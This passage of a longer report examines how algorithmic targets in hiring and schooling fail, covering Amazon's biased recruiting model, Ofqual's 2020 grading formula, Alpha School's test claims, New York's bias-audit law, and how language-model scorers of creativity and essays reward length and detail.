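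The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the ratings for software and other technical jobs favoured men. The models marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in the name of a club, and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They gave higher ratings to résumés with verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

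A shortage of women in the data does not fully explain this. If 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired a tenth of each group, a model trained to predict who was hired would gain no accuracy by marking down the word "women's". The penalty could arise if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate, or if the model scored résumés by their resemblance to a typical past one. Dastin does not report exactly what the models predicted, so either explanation is possible.

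The team edited the models to treat those terms as neutral, but other words could carry the same information. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

The tool was also bad at finding staff. Dastin's sources said it often recommended unqualified people, with results that were almost random. *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), a report in the trade magazine Recruiter, adds that it never returned strong candidates. Amazon got neither efficiency nor fairness from the tool, so the case is poor evidence that pursuing efficiency crowds out fairness. It is still good evidence that a model can pick up a preference for men without being told anyone's sex.

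Amazon replied that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, a statement Fortune (2018) also carried. The company did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at them but had never relied on them alone. Dastin does not say how many women the tool marked down, or establish that any of them missed out on a job because of it.

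Amazon now says it uses machine learning for some roles to move candidates forward without waiting for a recruiter, and sends everyone else's résumé to its recruiting team. By the company's own assessment, successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses this tool. The tool does not reject anyone for a low score, which limits the harm from a mistake as long as the automatic picks do not fill all the places.

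### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, had to find another way to award grades, including the A-level grades that universities use to select students. The education secretary wanted the distribution of grades to be similar to that of other years.

Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked their pupils in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) shows why the regulator did not use the teachers' grades alone. Those grades would have raised the share of A-level grades at A or above from 25.2 per cent in 2019 to 37.7 per cent in 2020. Between 2018 and 2019, that share had changed by one percentage point. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed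 said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

Ofqual therefore made stable national results its target and used a formula to reach it. The formula used ordinary statistics, not machine learning, but it set individual pupils' grades much as an AI system might.

An invented history class of 20 pupils shows how it worked. Ofqual started with the school's own past results. Suppose 15 per cent of the school's history pupils had got an A or better over the previous three years. Ofqual then checked whether this year's class was stronger than earlier ones, using the exams that pupils had taken at 16. If national records suggested that 25 per cent of pupils like this year's would get an A or better, compared with 20 per cent of pupils like the earlier ones, the class earned an extra 5 points. The formula was

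P = c + r × (q − p),

where c is the school's past result, q the national prediction for this year's pupils, p the same prediction for past pupils, and r the share of pupils whose earlier exam results Ofqual could find (in whichever was lower, the past data or this year's). If r is 1, then P is 15 + (25 − 20), or 20 per cent, and four of the 20 pupils get an A or better. If Ofqual could match only half the pupils, the class would gain 2.5 points instead of 5.

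Ofqual repeated this for every grade, which gave the class a fixed number of places at each. It then filled the places in the order of the teacher's ranking.

| Grade | Pupils given this grade by the teacher | Places under the formula | Ranks filling those places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 to 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 11 to 16 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 17 and 18 |
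| E | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Ungraded | 0 | 1 | 20 |

Seven of the 20 pupils get a lower grade than their teacher gave them. The teacher expected the pupil ranked last to get a D, but that pupil fails because one in 20 of the school's past pupils failed. The calculation doesn't use the teacher's grades, so the results would have been the same if she had given everybody an A*.

Finally, Ofqual turned these provisional grades into marks and moved the grade boundaries for the whole country until the totals fitted the national prediction. Pupils closest to a boundary were the first to move up or down.

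The formula was unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than about 15 pupils in a subject, taking past years into account. The smallest classes kept their teachers' grades entirely. This was statistically sensible, but it meant that only pupils in small classes benefited from their teachers' optimism. In Latin, 72 per cent of schools and colleges had classes small enough to keep the teachers' grades, and the share of pupils with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, the corresponding figures were 9 per cent and 0.4 points.

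Pupils received their results on 13 August. According to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020), the process had lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.26 per cent. Most reductions were by one grade, but the breakdown in Research Professional News (2020) implies that about 25,000 were by two or more.

Before the results came out, Ofqual had judged the formula mainly by how often it would have predicted pupils' exact grades in 2019. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants, more than 90 per cent of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But one grade can decide whether a pupil gets a university place. The tests also assumed that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly, which nobody could check in 2020.

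Ofqual also checked for bias between groups of pupils and found no evidence that the process introduced any. Its *Annex Q* (2020) reports similar adjustments across socio-economic groups, with larger reductions for pupils from better-off areas at A and A* and for poorer pupils at lower grades. These averages do not show whether the formula was fair to individuals. Two equally able pupils could get different grades because of how earlier pupils at their schools had done. If nobody at a school had ever earned an A* in a subject and the 2020 class had no better prior results than earlier classes, the formula allotted the school no A*, even for its best pupil.

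On 17 August Ofqual dropped the formula. The exam board AQA's *Summer results* (2020) confirmed that pupils would receive their teacher's grade wherever it was higher than the calculated one. Ofqual's chair, Taylor, acknowledged students' distress in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* and said the change was the best way to relieve it. The education secretary, Williamson (2020), apologised in *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results* and conceded that the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could fix.

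The withdrawal also caused the jump in results that Ofqual had set out to prevent. Pupils kept the higher of two grades, so national results had to rise at least as far as the teachers' grades implied. With the national totals fixed, Ofqual could raise one pupil's grade only by lowering another's. The goals conflicted more clearly here than in Amazon's case, because the formula kept national results fairly steady, with A grades and above up by 2.4 percentage points, by overruling judgements about individuals.

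### Alpha School

Alpha School is an American chain of private schools where software teaches the core subjects in about two hours a day. Adults called guides motivate the pupils but do not teach those subjects, and pupils spend afternoons in workshops on skills such as public speaking. The New York Times estimated that the chain has about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 campuses (cited in Arshad, 2026, *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day*).

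Alpha School's main target is growth on MAP, a standardised American test that adjusts its questions to each pupil. The school's *Inside the Movement Redefining School* (2025) claims that pupils learn twice as fast as their peers, average 2.6 times the usual growth and rank in the top 1 per cent nationally. The software also awards a point for every minute of work that it verifies as productive.

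Piper (2026) explains in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers* how such multiples are calculated. A pupil's expected gain is the median gain of pupils in the same grade with the same starting score. A third-grader who is expected to gain 7 points and gains 14 has grown "2x". The multiple becomes nearly meaningless for older pupils who already score well, because their expected gains are tiny. A strong ninth-grade reader may be expected to gain 0.23 points over a year, so a gain of 2 points, which is well within random variation, counts as almost 9x. An Alpha parent told Piper that the school averages such multiples across pupils. If so, averaging this pupil with one who made exactly the expected gain would give about 5x.

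Alpha's own test results support a smaller figure. Alpha School's *Student Growth Summary Report* (2025) covers 148 pupils in mathematics from kindergarten to eighth grade. Each grade's average gain was 1.4 to 2.2 times the expected gain in mathematics and 1.2 to 2.1 times in reading. It was at least double the expected gain in three of the nine grades in mathematics and in one in reading. These are still strong results, but each grade had at most 23 pupils, and the school offers large prizes for doing well on the tests, which most schools in the comparison presumably do not.

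Later results are similar. Arshad reports internal data, first published by the New York Times, showing that 42 per cent of pupils met the 2x goal in both mathematics and reading. That is well below the advertised result, but doubling the expected gain is demanding, since half of comparable pupils grow less than 1x by definition. Pupils who started at or below the national median in mathematics did worse, with 37 per cent meeting the goal in that subject by winter.

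### What selection does to Alpha's claims

Good scores at Alpha could come from its teaching or from the pupils it admits. Meyer's *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?* lists the ways the school filters pupils. Most campuses charge $40,000 to $75,000 a year. Children attend a trial day, must not have been suspended or expelled elsewhere, and must be what the school calls coachable. Meyer works for Amplify, which sells teaching materials to ordinary schools, but the list comes from Alpha's application pages and interviews with its founders.

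The growth report contains a sign of this selection. Alpha's kindergarten class was already at the 99th percentile in mathematics in the first week of the autumn term, when Alpha could have taught most of the children very little, though a few may have attended its pre-kindergarten. Comparing gains instead of final scores removes part of the problem, because it measures each pupil against others with the same starting score, but it does not remove differences in parents' help, motivation or prizes. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the MAP system, said in Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* that the scores may reflect who attends the school.

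Unbound Academy, a free online public school in Arizona with Alpha's co-founder on its board, offers a rough check because it uses the same model but cannot choose its pupils. It finished its first year in 2026. The table shows the share of pupils who reached the state's standard.

| Subject | Unbound's projection | Result | Arizona average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| English | 65% | 28% | 42% |

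Meyer notes that these pupils may have started further behind than the school expected. Without their earlier scores, the results cannot show how much they learned. The model may work differently online than on a private campus. Still, the results do show that Alpha's leaders were badly wrong about what the model would achieve with a less selected group.

The Texas Tribune (2026), investigating with ProPublica, found a similar gap at a struggling Austin school that used Alpha's platform. An Alpha leader told Texas officials that 50 to 60 per cent of pupils there now passed state exams. State figures showed that the pass rate had risen from 19 to 21 per cent and that the share of pupils working at grade level had fallen from 10 per cent to zero.

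### Pupils held to software targets

In October 2025 WIRED reported on families who had become unhappy with Alpha. According to Arshad, guides and parents told the magazine that children were staying up late to hit their targets. One parent, whose 13-year-old read well above grade level, described the stress and anxiety involved.

CNN reported similar complaints in January 2026 about Alpha's campus in Brownsville, Texas. *What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, cites documents from the 2023–24 school year in which about half a dozen families raised concerns about the teaching and the anxiety the software's targets were causing. At a 2023 meeting, parents described children logging extra hours to improve their numbers, sometimes in tears. Jessica Lopez, who withdrew her two daughters, said they had met their academic targets on paper but had gone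 from curious to fixated on metrics. When they moved to a public school, she found they had fallen behind.

If Lopez is right, her daughters lost curiosity and the targets were also an inaccurate measure of their learning. Another Brownsville parent, Jennifer Gabler, told CNN that her three children had thrived, and that the youngest was so excited to learn that she chose to do extra work at home. Neither family's experience shows what is typical.

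Alpha denied any link between its schools and anxiety. It told CNN that the early Brownsville campus had used a partly home-schooled model that was nothing like its current schools. An Alpha spokesperson told the Texas Tribune that WIRED had received documents contradicting its central claims and had not reflected them accurately. She did not share the documents, saying that some of the strongest evidence was children's mental health and personal records. That is a legitimate reason to withhold them, but outsiders cannot judge the dispute without them.

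Alpha School's *Limitless Learning, Measurable Growth* states that the school surveys pupils every six weeks and that over 90 per cent report loving their school experience. This counts against the idea that most pupils are miserable. But the school runs the survey itself, it leaves out families who have left, and a Stanford education researcher told CNN that Alpha refuses to allow independent research.

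The timetable keeps software lessons to the morning and reserves the afternoon for other skills, which should protect wider development, but the lessons sometimes overrun. In Houston, where two public schools are piloting the software, the district's superintendent said pupils had spent more time on the apps than planned, which left less time for other activities. This is the shift from untested to tested work that the multitask model predicts, though nobody has measured what the pupils lost.

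### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City instead made employers publish a measure of fairness. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or selects people for jobs or promotion and that largely replaces or strongly influences human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

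The law requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. If a tool scores people without selecting any of them, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B take a test, and 52 from A and 48 from B score above the median. The ratio is 48 ÷ 52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are from A and 6 from B, the ratio among those interviewed is 0.43. The published ratio can therefore look fair even when the choice of whom to interview is very unequal. An audit may also combine data from several employers, which can hide gaps in particular jobs, as the pymetrics records showed.

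The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies by publishing that figure, although that might lead to a discrimination lawsuit. An employer that expects a bad result has a reason to decide that its software does not count as a covered tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have judged that theirs fell outside the law's definition. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posted nothing broke the law, and the paper's title refers to this problem.

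The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work in December 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that among 32 companies the department had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's team found 17 possible cases. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently, did little to look for violations itself and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

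Relying on complaints was likely to fail because applicants often do not know that software screened them. An employer that hides its tool is therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that discloses it and posts a poor ratio.

There is no good evidence that the law has made hiring fairer. Employers did not have to publish ratios before it took effect, so there is no baseline, and the few that publish now may well be those with the best results. Most employers never came under real pressure to improve their ratios, so the case is more a failure of disclosure and enforcement than a test of whether a fairness target works.

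Other legal efforts rely less on a single ratio. The European Union's AI Act classes software for recruitment, school admissions and marking pupils' work as high-risk. Makers of such software will have to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act separately bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software, and in May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies that its software discriminates,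 and neither ruling decided whether it does.

### What these cases can establish

A well-documented case proves that a particular failure happened, and it can reveal a mechanism nobody had thought to test, such as a model marking down the word "women's". But it does not show how common such failures are. Dastin's sources came forward about a project that had collapsed, and a recruiting tool that worked would have made a much less interesting story. Reporters can also find parents who are angry with a school more easily than parents who are mildly satisfied.

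Ofqual's records are unusually complete because one public body graded the whole country, so the share of lowered grades is known exactly. But they describe a single emergency, when there were no exams to check the grades against. In New York, the Comptroller found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, which gives a rate for the city only if those companies were typical of its employers.

To estimate how often hiring software fails, researchers would need to draw a random sample from a list of the systems in use. Local Law 144 could have created such a list for New York City, but it lets employers post audits on their own websites and does not require them to register their tools with the city.

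## Measuring creativity, emotional development and other goals that tests miss

A developer can add creativity or curiosity to a target only if somebody can score that quality. The score also has to be repeatable (reliability) and measure what it is meant to measure (construct validity).

In the *PISA Rescoring project* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, researchers rescored teenagers' answers to a creativity test. To check reliability, two judges first marked the same 100 answers from 1 (least creative) to 7. One judge could mark the rest alone only once the two sets of marks had a correlation above 0.75 and seldom differed by more than a point.

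An essay's word count shows why reliability is not enough. Anyone who counts again gets the same number, and *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) found a correlation of 0.73 between the length of American school essays and human raters' scores. But a pupil can double the count by padding, without improving the essay. Word count therefore has poor construct validity as a measure of good writing, and it would become a worse guide once pupils knew it mattered. A measure with respectable origins can still fail, as the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index did.

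### Unusual uses for a fork

The best-known creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. In the Alternate Uses Task, people think of unusual uses for an ordinary object. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 81 psychology students who had three minutes for a shoe and three for a fork. One student suggested painting with the fork, and another proposed laying it across an anthill as a bridge for the ants.

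Researchers can count a person's ideas and the categories they fall into, and note how much detail each idea contains. Originality requires judgement, so trained raters usually mark each idea from 1 to 5 based on how uncommon it is, how far it departs from how people usually think about the object, and how clever it is.

Raters are expensive and get tired, so researchers have tried to automate this. An older method represents the object and the idea as arrows in a space of word meanings and calculates

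semantic distance = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the arrows. For "shovel" and "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase", the angle is 68 degrees and the distance 0.63. But nonsense can also be a long way from "shovel". Newer programs learn from human ratings instead. One of them, OCSAI, is a language model fine-tuned on 27,217 rated ideas. In earlier studies its scores reached a correlation of up to 0.81 with human ratings, compared with 0.20 for semantic distance.

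Domanti and colleagues found weaker agreement. OCSAI's correlation with human raters was 0.59 for the students' ideas and only 0.28 once the data included ideas from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot. This may be partly because about 94 per cent of the human ratings were a 2, which left little variation for a program to predict.

The programs also rated the chatbot's ideas higher, while the human raters preferred those of the more creative half of the students. Domanti and colleagues then cut each answer down to its core idea. The table shows average scores out of 5, including those ChatGPT-4o gave as a rater.

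| Rater | More creative students | Less creative students | ChatGPT-4o's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, full answers | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| ChatGPT-4o, full answers | 3.07 | 2.37 | 3.49 |
| ChatGPT-4o, core ideas only | 2.78 | 2.04 | 2.06 |

Without the extra detail, the chatbot's lead disappeared. OCSAI and a third program, CLAUS, also no longer ranked the chatbot first. This suggests that the programs had been rewarding elaboration more than originality. A tutor trained to raise such a score could do so by teaching children to add detail to ordinary ideas.

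Developers can reduce this bias, but progress has been modest. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), a paper on scoring longer creative tasks, reports a method that lowered the correlation between an answer's length and its score by about 6 per cent, compared with asking a model directly for a score.

### The PISA test of creative thinking

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, first covered creative thinking in 2022, in 64 countries and economies. Each participating pupil spent an hour on the tasks, which the OECD's *Measuring creative thinking* describes. Pupils wrote captions and dialogues, designed posters, and suggested ways to make a library accessible to wheelchair users. Some tasks required several ideas that differed from one another, and others required one original idea or an original improvement.

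In one task, pupils wrote a conversation between the Sun and the Earth. Conversations about the weather or global warming normally earned partial credit because many pupils think of those themes, while one about friendship earned full credit. PISA treats an idea as original if few other pupils have it, which makes the test hard to use as a target. If teachers taught every class to write about friendship, scores would rise without anyone becoming more creative. The lesson would no longer raise scores if the OECD then added friendship to its list of conventional themes.

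*The construction of the reporting scale and data adjudication for creative thinking* reports that pupils' results on different tasks were only weakly related. After seeing the data, the OECD dropped four tasks, revised its lists of conventional themes for 14 others, and threw out most answers submitted within 15 seconds. These decisions were sensible, since nobody can know which ideas are rare before reading the answers, but they also gave the OECD a good deal of freedom to adjust the test once it had the answers. It chose a coarse scale from 0 to 60, partly to signal that the results were less reliable than PISA's other scores. This scale can show large differences between countries, but it is too rough to guide a tutor's decisions about one child.

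The OECD's *Student performance in creative thinking* reports a correlation of 0.67 between creative thinking and mathematics, compared with 0.87 between mathematics and science, so the creativity test seems to measure something partly different. The OECD emphasises that only about 28 per cent of the variation in creative thinking is uniquely associated with mathematics, but this excludes variation that mathematics shares with gender and social background. The total overlap, calculated by squaring 0.67, is about 45 per cent.

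A mathematics score is a reasonable but incomplete guide to creative thinking. About half of the pupils in the top fifth for mathematics were also in the top fifth for creative thinking, compared with 14 per cent of those in the middle fifth for mathematics. Czechia, Hong Kong, Macao and Chinese Taipei scored above the OECD average in mathematics, reading and science but not in creative thinking.

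None of this shows whether pursuing mathematics scores harms creativity, because the correlation compares different pupils at one moment. Children from supportive homes may do well at both, even if each hour of extra drill replaces an hour of creative work.

### What essay scorers reward

Essays are among the few ordinary school tasks with room for an original argument, so how they are scored automatically matters for creativity. Rangel and Davalos used 18 open-weight language models, which anyone can download, to score 1,000 essays by pupils in grades 6 to 10. They measured agreement with human raters on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more heavily. Real exams usually require agreement of at least 0.70.

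| Method | Agreement with human raters |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 0.60 |
| Essay length alone | 0.69 |
| Three best models plus length | 0.76 |
| A second human rater | 0.75 |

For the two methods that use length, the researchers used 100 human-scored essays to set the cutoff for each mark. The best proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, also reached 0.75, on a sample of only 50 essays.

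The models relied on length less than people did, with a typical correlation of 0.42 compared with 0.73. Adding length made the scores more human because it copied the raters' habit. In one fitted version, the formula was

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × m + 1.39 × ln(w),

where m is the average mark from the three models and w the number of words. If all three models give a 305-word essay a 3, then s is about 2.75 and the final mark is 3. If the pupil pads it to 610 words and the models still give it a 3, then s is about 3.7 and the mark becomes 4. Longer essays often do contain fuller arguments, so the formula may work well on essays by pupils who have never heard of it. A developer who judged it only by agreement with human raters would not notice that it rewards padding.

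At university level, AI markers placed more weight on form than human markers did. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared human marks with those given by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Features such as length, vocabulary and sentence complexity, together with the university, explained 38.5 per cent of the variation in the averaged AI marks and 11.1 per cent in the human marks. Length and rich vocabulary went with higher marks from both, but complex sentences did so only with the AI.

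Some of that gap arises because averaging three models removes random variation, while a single human mark contains plenty of it. But the figures for individual models were still 32 to 36.5 per cent. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) also found that the older open-weight models they tested often marked grammar and conventions more harshly than people did.

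The British study also found that AI gave first-class work about 12 points too few and work below 50 about 12 points too many. Deborah Talmi, who leads the project, said in the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* that heavy use of AI would produce marking that "underestimates brilliance". The 12-point figure probably overstates the problem a little, because some of the essays with the highest human marks had generous markers. Still, the AI marks were more tightly bunched than the human ones at every university. The models were also very reliable, giving nearly the same marks when they scored 165 assignments five times each.

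None of these studies measured originality separately. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, tried to, using a program to extract each essay's claims and calculate how unusual they were among essays on the same topic. They compared 1,375 essays by American pupils with 1,000 by AI. The AI essays averaged 0.998 out of 1 for logical quality, against 0.609 for the pupils' essays, but the claims in the AI essays were only about a fifth as rare.

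Inoshita and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.67 between quality and the rarity of claims, which they describe as a trade-off, but that interpretation is doubtful. The published averages and spreads imply that if the calculation pooled pupils' and AI essays, the gap between the two groups would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.64. The result would then mainly show that AI essays are tidy and conventional, and a pupil who learned to argue more logically might not become less original.

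The rarity score is also too unstable for classroom use. One part of it measures how unusual an essay's structure is. In samples of 30 to 50 essays, this part ranked pupils quite differently than it did in the full collection, with a correlation of only about 0.5. Changing the language model that extracted the arguments also changed the overall scores considerably.

A small Estonian experiment suggests how a scorer that ignores originality might treat AI writing. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 school-leaving essays, then graded them and gave 19 full marks. Of 764 pupils' essays, one human grader had given full marks to seven and another to two. No person graded the AI essays, so they may have been excellent, but a pupil who wanted the best mark from this grader would have had good reason to let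 AI write the essay. According to Microsoft's review of learning outcomes, students who use AI for creative problem-solving can produce work that is more complete and detailed but less original, which a scorer that favours detail would record as an improvement.

### Asking pupils about themselves

Researchers mostly measure socio-emotional development with questionnaires. In the OECD's Survey on Social and Emotional Skills, first run in ten cities in 2019, 10- and 15-year-olds rate how strongly they agree with short statements about themselves. The survey covers skills such as curiosity, empathy, self-control and persistence. In the first round, the 15-year-olds reported less curiosity and creativity on average than the 10-year-olds. The older students may really have been less curious and creative, or they may have judged themselves by a stricter standard.

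Pupils tend to rate themselves against the people around them, which psychologists call reference bias. Suppose a girl finishes her homework four days out of five. She will probably call herself hard-working if most of her classmates manage two days, but she may call herself lazy if they all finish it every day. A school that persuaded all its pupils to work harder could therefore see no change in its survey results, or even a fall.

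Something like this seems to have happened in Boston. Martin West and colleagues reported in 2016 that pupils at certain charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, improved their test scores more than other pupils but rated themselves lower on self-control and persistence. These schools were known for strict discipline and high expectations. They may have harmed pupils' self-control and persistence, but it is at least as likely that they raised pupils' idea of what self-control requires.

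In *Measurement Matters* (2015), the psychologists Angela Duckworth and David Yeager reviewed questionnaires for pupils, ratings by teachers, and tasks that test self-control directly, and found serious weaknesses in each. Pupils can give the answer that adults want, teachers may let one impression colour every rating, and children get better at a task with practice. They wanted schools to develop these qualities and thought existing measures were useful for research and for improving teaching, but warned against using the scores to reward or punish schools.

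Random assignment reduces the problem, because schools in each group start with similar standards on average. The Pakistani trial, which found that test-score pay probably reduced students' love of learning, used random assignment. Research on AI in education often relies on weaker evidence. Microsoft's review cites an analysis of 69 experiments with ChatGPT that measured higher-order thinking through self-reports. It also describes a creative task in which students who found ChatGPT more useful were more likely to overestimate the originality of their work.

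### What teachers change besides test scores

School records provide evidence that does not depend on pupils' opinions of themselves. *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (Jackson, 2018) used these records to study teachers' effects on absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils repeated ninth grade. The data covered about 533,800 ninth-graders in North Carolina between 2005 and 2012, according to Education Next's *Teachers’ impact on student behavior matters more for student success*.

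Jackson combined these records into a behaviour index. He then estimated how much each teacher raised pupils' test scores and improved their behaviour. The two effects were only weakly correlated, so a school that kept the teachers best at raising scores would lose many who were good at keeping children in class and out of trouble.

Teachers' effects on behaviour predicted larger improvements in high school completion and other long-run outcomes than their effects on test scores did. In an earlier version of the paper, Jackson (2016) found that using both kinds of measure, rather than test scores alone, more than doubled the share of teachers' long-run effects that he could predict.

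The Northern Kentucky Tribune's *Teachers’ impact on student behavior matters more for long-term academic success* reports that pupils one standard deviation above average on the behaviour index were 15.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time. This figure compares pupils who differ in many ways, so it doesn't measure the effect of a good teacher. The index also includes grades and progress to the next year, which are steps towards graduation.

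Jackson's study is still strong evidence that test scores leave out something valuable, but its behaviour index would not be a safe new target for schools. A teacher whose pay depended on the index could raise it by marking more generously or not reporting bad behaviour, without any change in the pupils.

### Games and video interviews

Vendors can check the trait scores they sell to employers against other measures of the same trait, or against how well people later do the job.

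In one well-known game, the player inflates a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns money, but the player loses it if the balloon bursts, so more pumps should indicate greater willingness to take risks. Renato Frey and colleagues tested this idea in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), giving about 1,500 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. People who described themselves as risk-takers on one questionnaire tended to do the same on others, but their results in games and similar tasks were only weakly related to those answers or to each other. An applicant's "risk-taking" score may therefore mostly reflect how she plays one game. Games can measure mental ability more successfully. Richard Landers and colleagues reported in 2022 that games they had designed to measure it gave results close to those of conventional tests.

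In *Automated video interview personality assessments* (2022), Louis Hickman and colleagues trained models to score personality in more than 1,000 mock video interviews. The evidence of validity was generally better when the models learned from interviewers' impressions than from the speakers' self-reports. Such a model may capture how someone comes across, which is useful in sales but is not the same as character.

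In 2021 journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from Retorio, a Munich company, that scores personality from video. An actress received different scores when she put on glasses or a headscarf, and adding a bookcase to the background of a video also changed the result. The same year, HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, saying that this added little to what it learned from their words.

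A game that does not measure risk-taking could still predict who will be a good salesperson. To find out, a firm could test all its applicants, hide the scores from the people making hiring decisions, and compare the scores with the new employees' work a year later. Psychologists have done many similar studies of traditional hiring methods. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) combined decades of these studies and estimated an average correlation of 0.42 between structured interviews and job performance.

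Comparable evidence for AI screening is scarce. The hiring trials and company records described earlier contained little information about how well people did their jobs, and the American guidelines gave firms little legal reason to validate a test that passed the four-fifths rule.

### Whether the scores should count

Supporters of measuring these goals argue that organisations neglect whatever they don't measure. Jackson's results support them, since a school that looked only at test scores would miss much of its best teachers' work. In the mid-2010s CORE, a group of large Californian school districts, acted on this view. It planned to base part of each school's rating on pupils' answers about their own social and emotional skills. Duckworth publicly opposed grading schools on these answers, although her own research had helped to make people interested in such traits.

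In California, West found that schools whose pupils rated themselves higher tended to have better grades, test scores and attendance. Reference bias as strong as Boston's would have weakened or reversed that pattern. But a teacher can coach a child to tick "strongly agree" in minutes, and these pupils answered before the results counted towards anything. The data therefore cannot show how teachers would have behaved once a school's reputation depended on the answers.

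The two sides disagree more about whether results should have consequences than about whether to measure. The questionnaire in the Pakistani trial was informative partly because nobody's pay depended on it. A school could keep that advantage by regularly surveying a sample of its pupils without attaching consequences to the results, but a head teacher under pressure to raise test scores could then ignore them.

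Software makes high stakes even riskier. A teacher might think of a few ways to improve a curiosity score, but a company can test thousands of versions of a tutor and keep whichever scores highest. Any flaw in the questionnaire, such as scoring cheerful answers too highly, would then affect which version the company keeps. Current measures of creativity and emotional development seem good enough to detect serious harm to a large group, but they are not good enough for a program to maximise.

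### Privacy and the European ban

Better measurement can also mean more surveillance. An AI tutor that tracked a child's frustration, confidence and friendships would hold an intimate record. Few children could refuse such tracking, and applicants who need a job are not much freer to refuse it. Perfect measurements would not remove this objection, and greater accuracy might strengthen it.

How much data an organisation needs depends on what it wants to do. A school that wants to know whether curiosity is declining can survey a random sample of pupils anonymously, but a tutor that adapts to each child's mood has to identify the child and keep measuring their mood.

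Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. The European Commission's guidelines apply it to recruitment as well as to existing employees. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

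Lawmakers' main reasons were the imbalance of power at work and in schools, and doubts about the science. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that adults scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Software that treated a scowl as anger would miss most angry people and misjudge some who were concentrating.

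The ban still permits a good deal. Under the guidelines, a school may not use cameras to infer whether pupils are interested in a lesson, but it may use a tutoring system that detects frustration from the content of pupils' typed messages, because the words themselves are not biometric data. Software that scores conscientiousness from video interviews may also fall outside the ban, since conscientiousness is a trait, not an emotion, though the Act still classes such recruitment software as high-risk.

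## Writing several goals into one objective

An employer that can measure speed and fairness still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. It also has to choose among many measures of fairness. People make these choices before anyone writes a formula, and the result depends on who makes them.

### Who chooses the criteria

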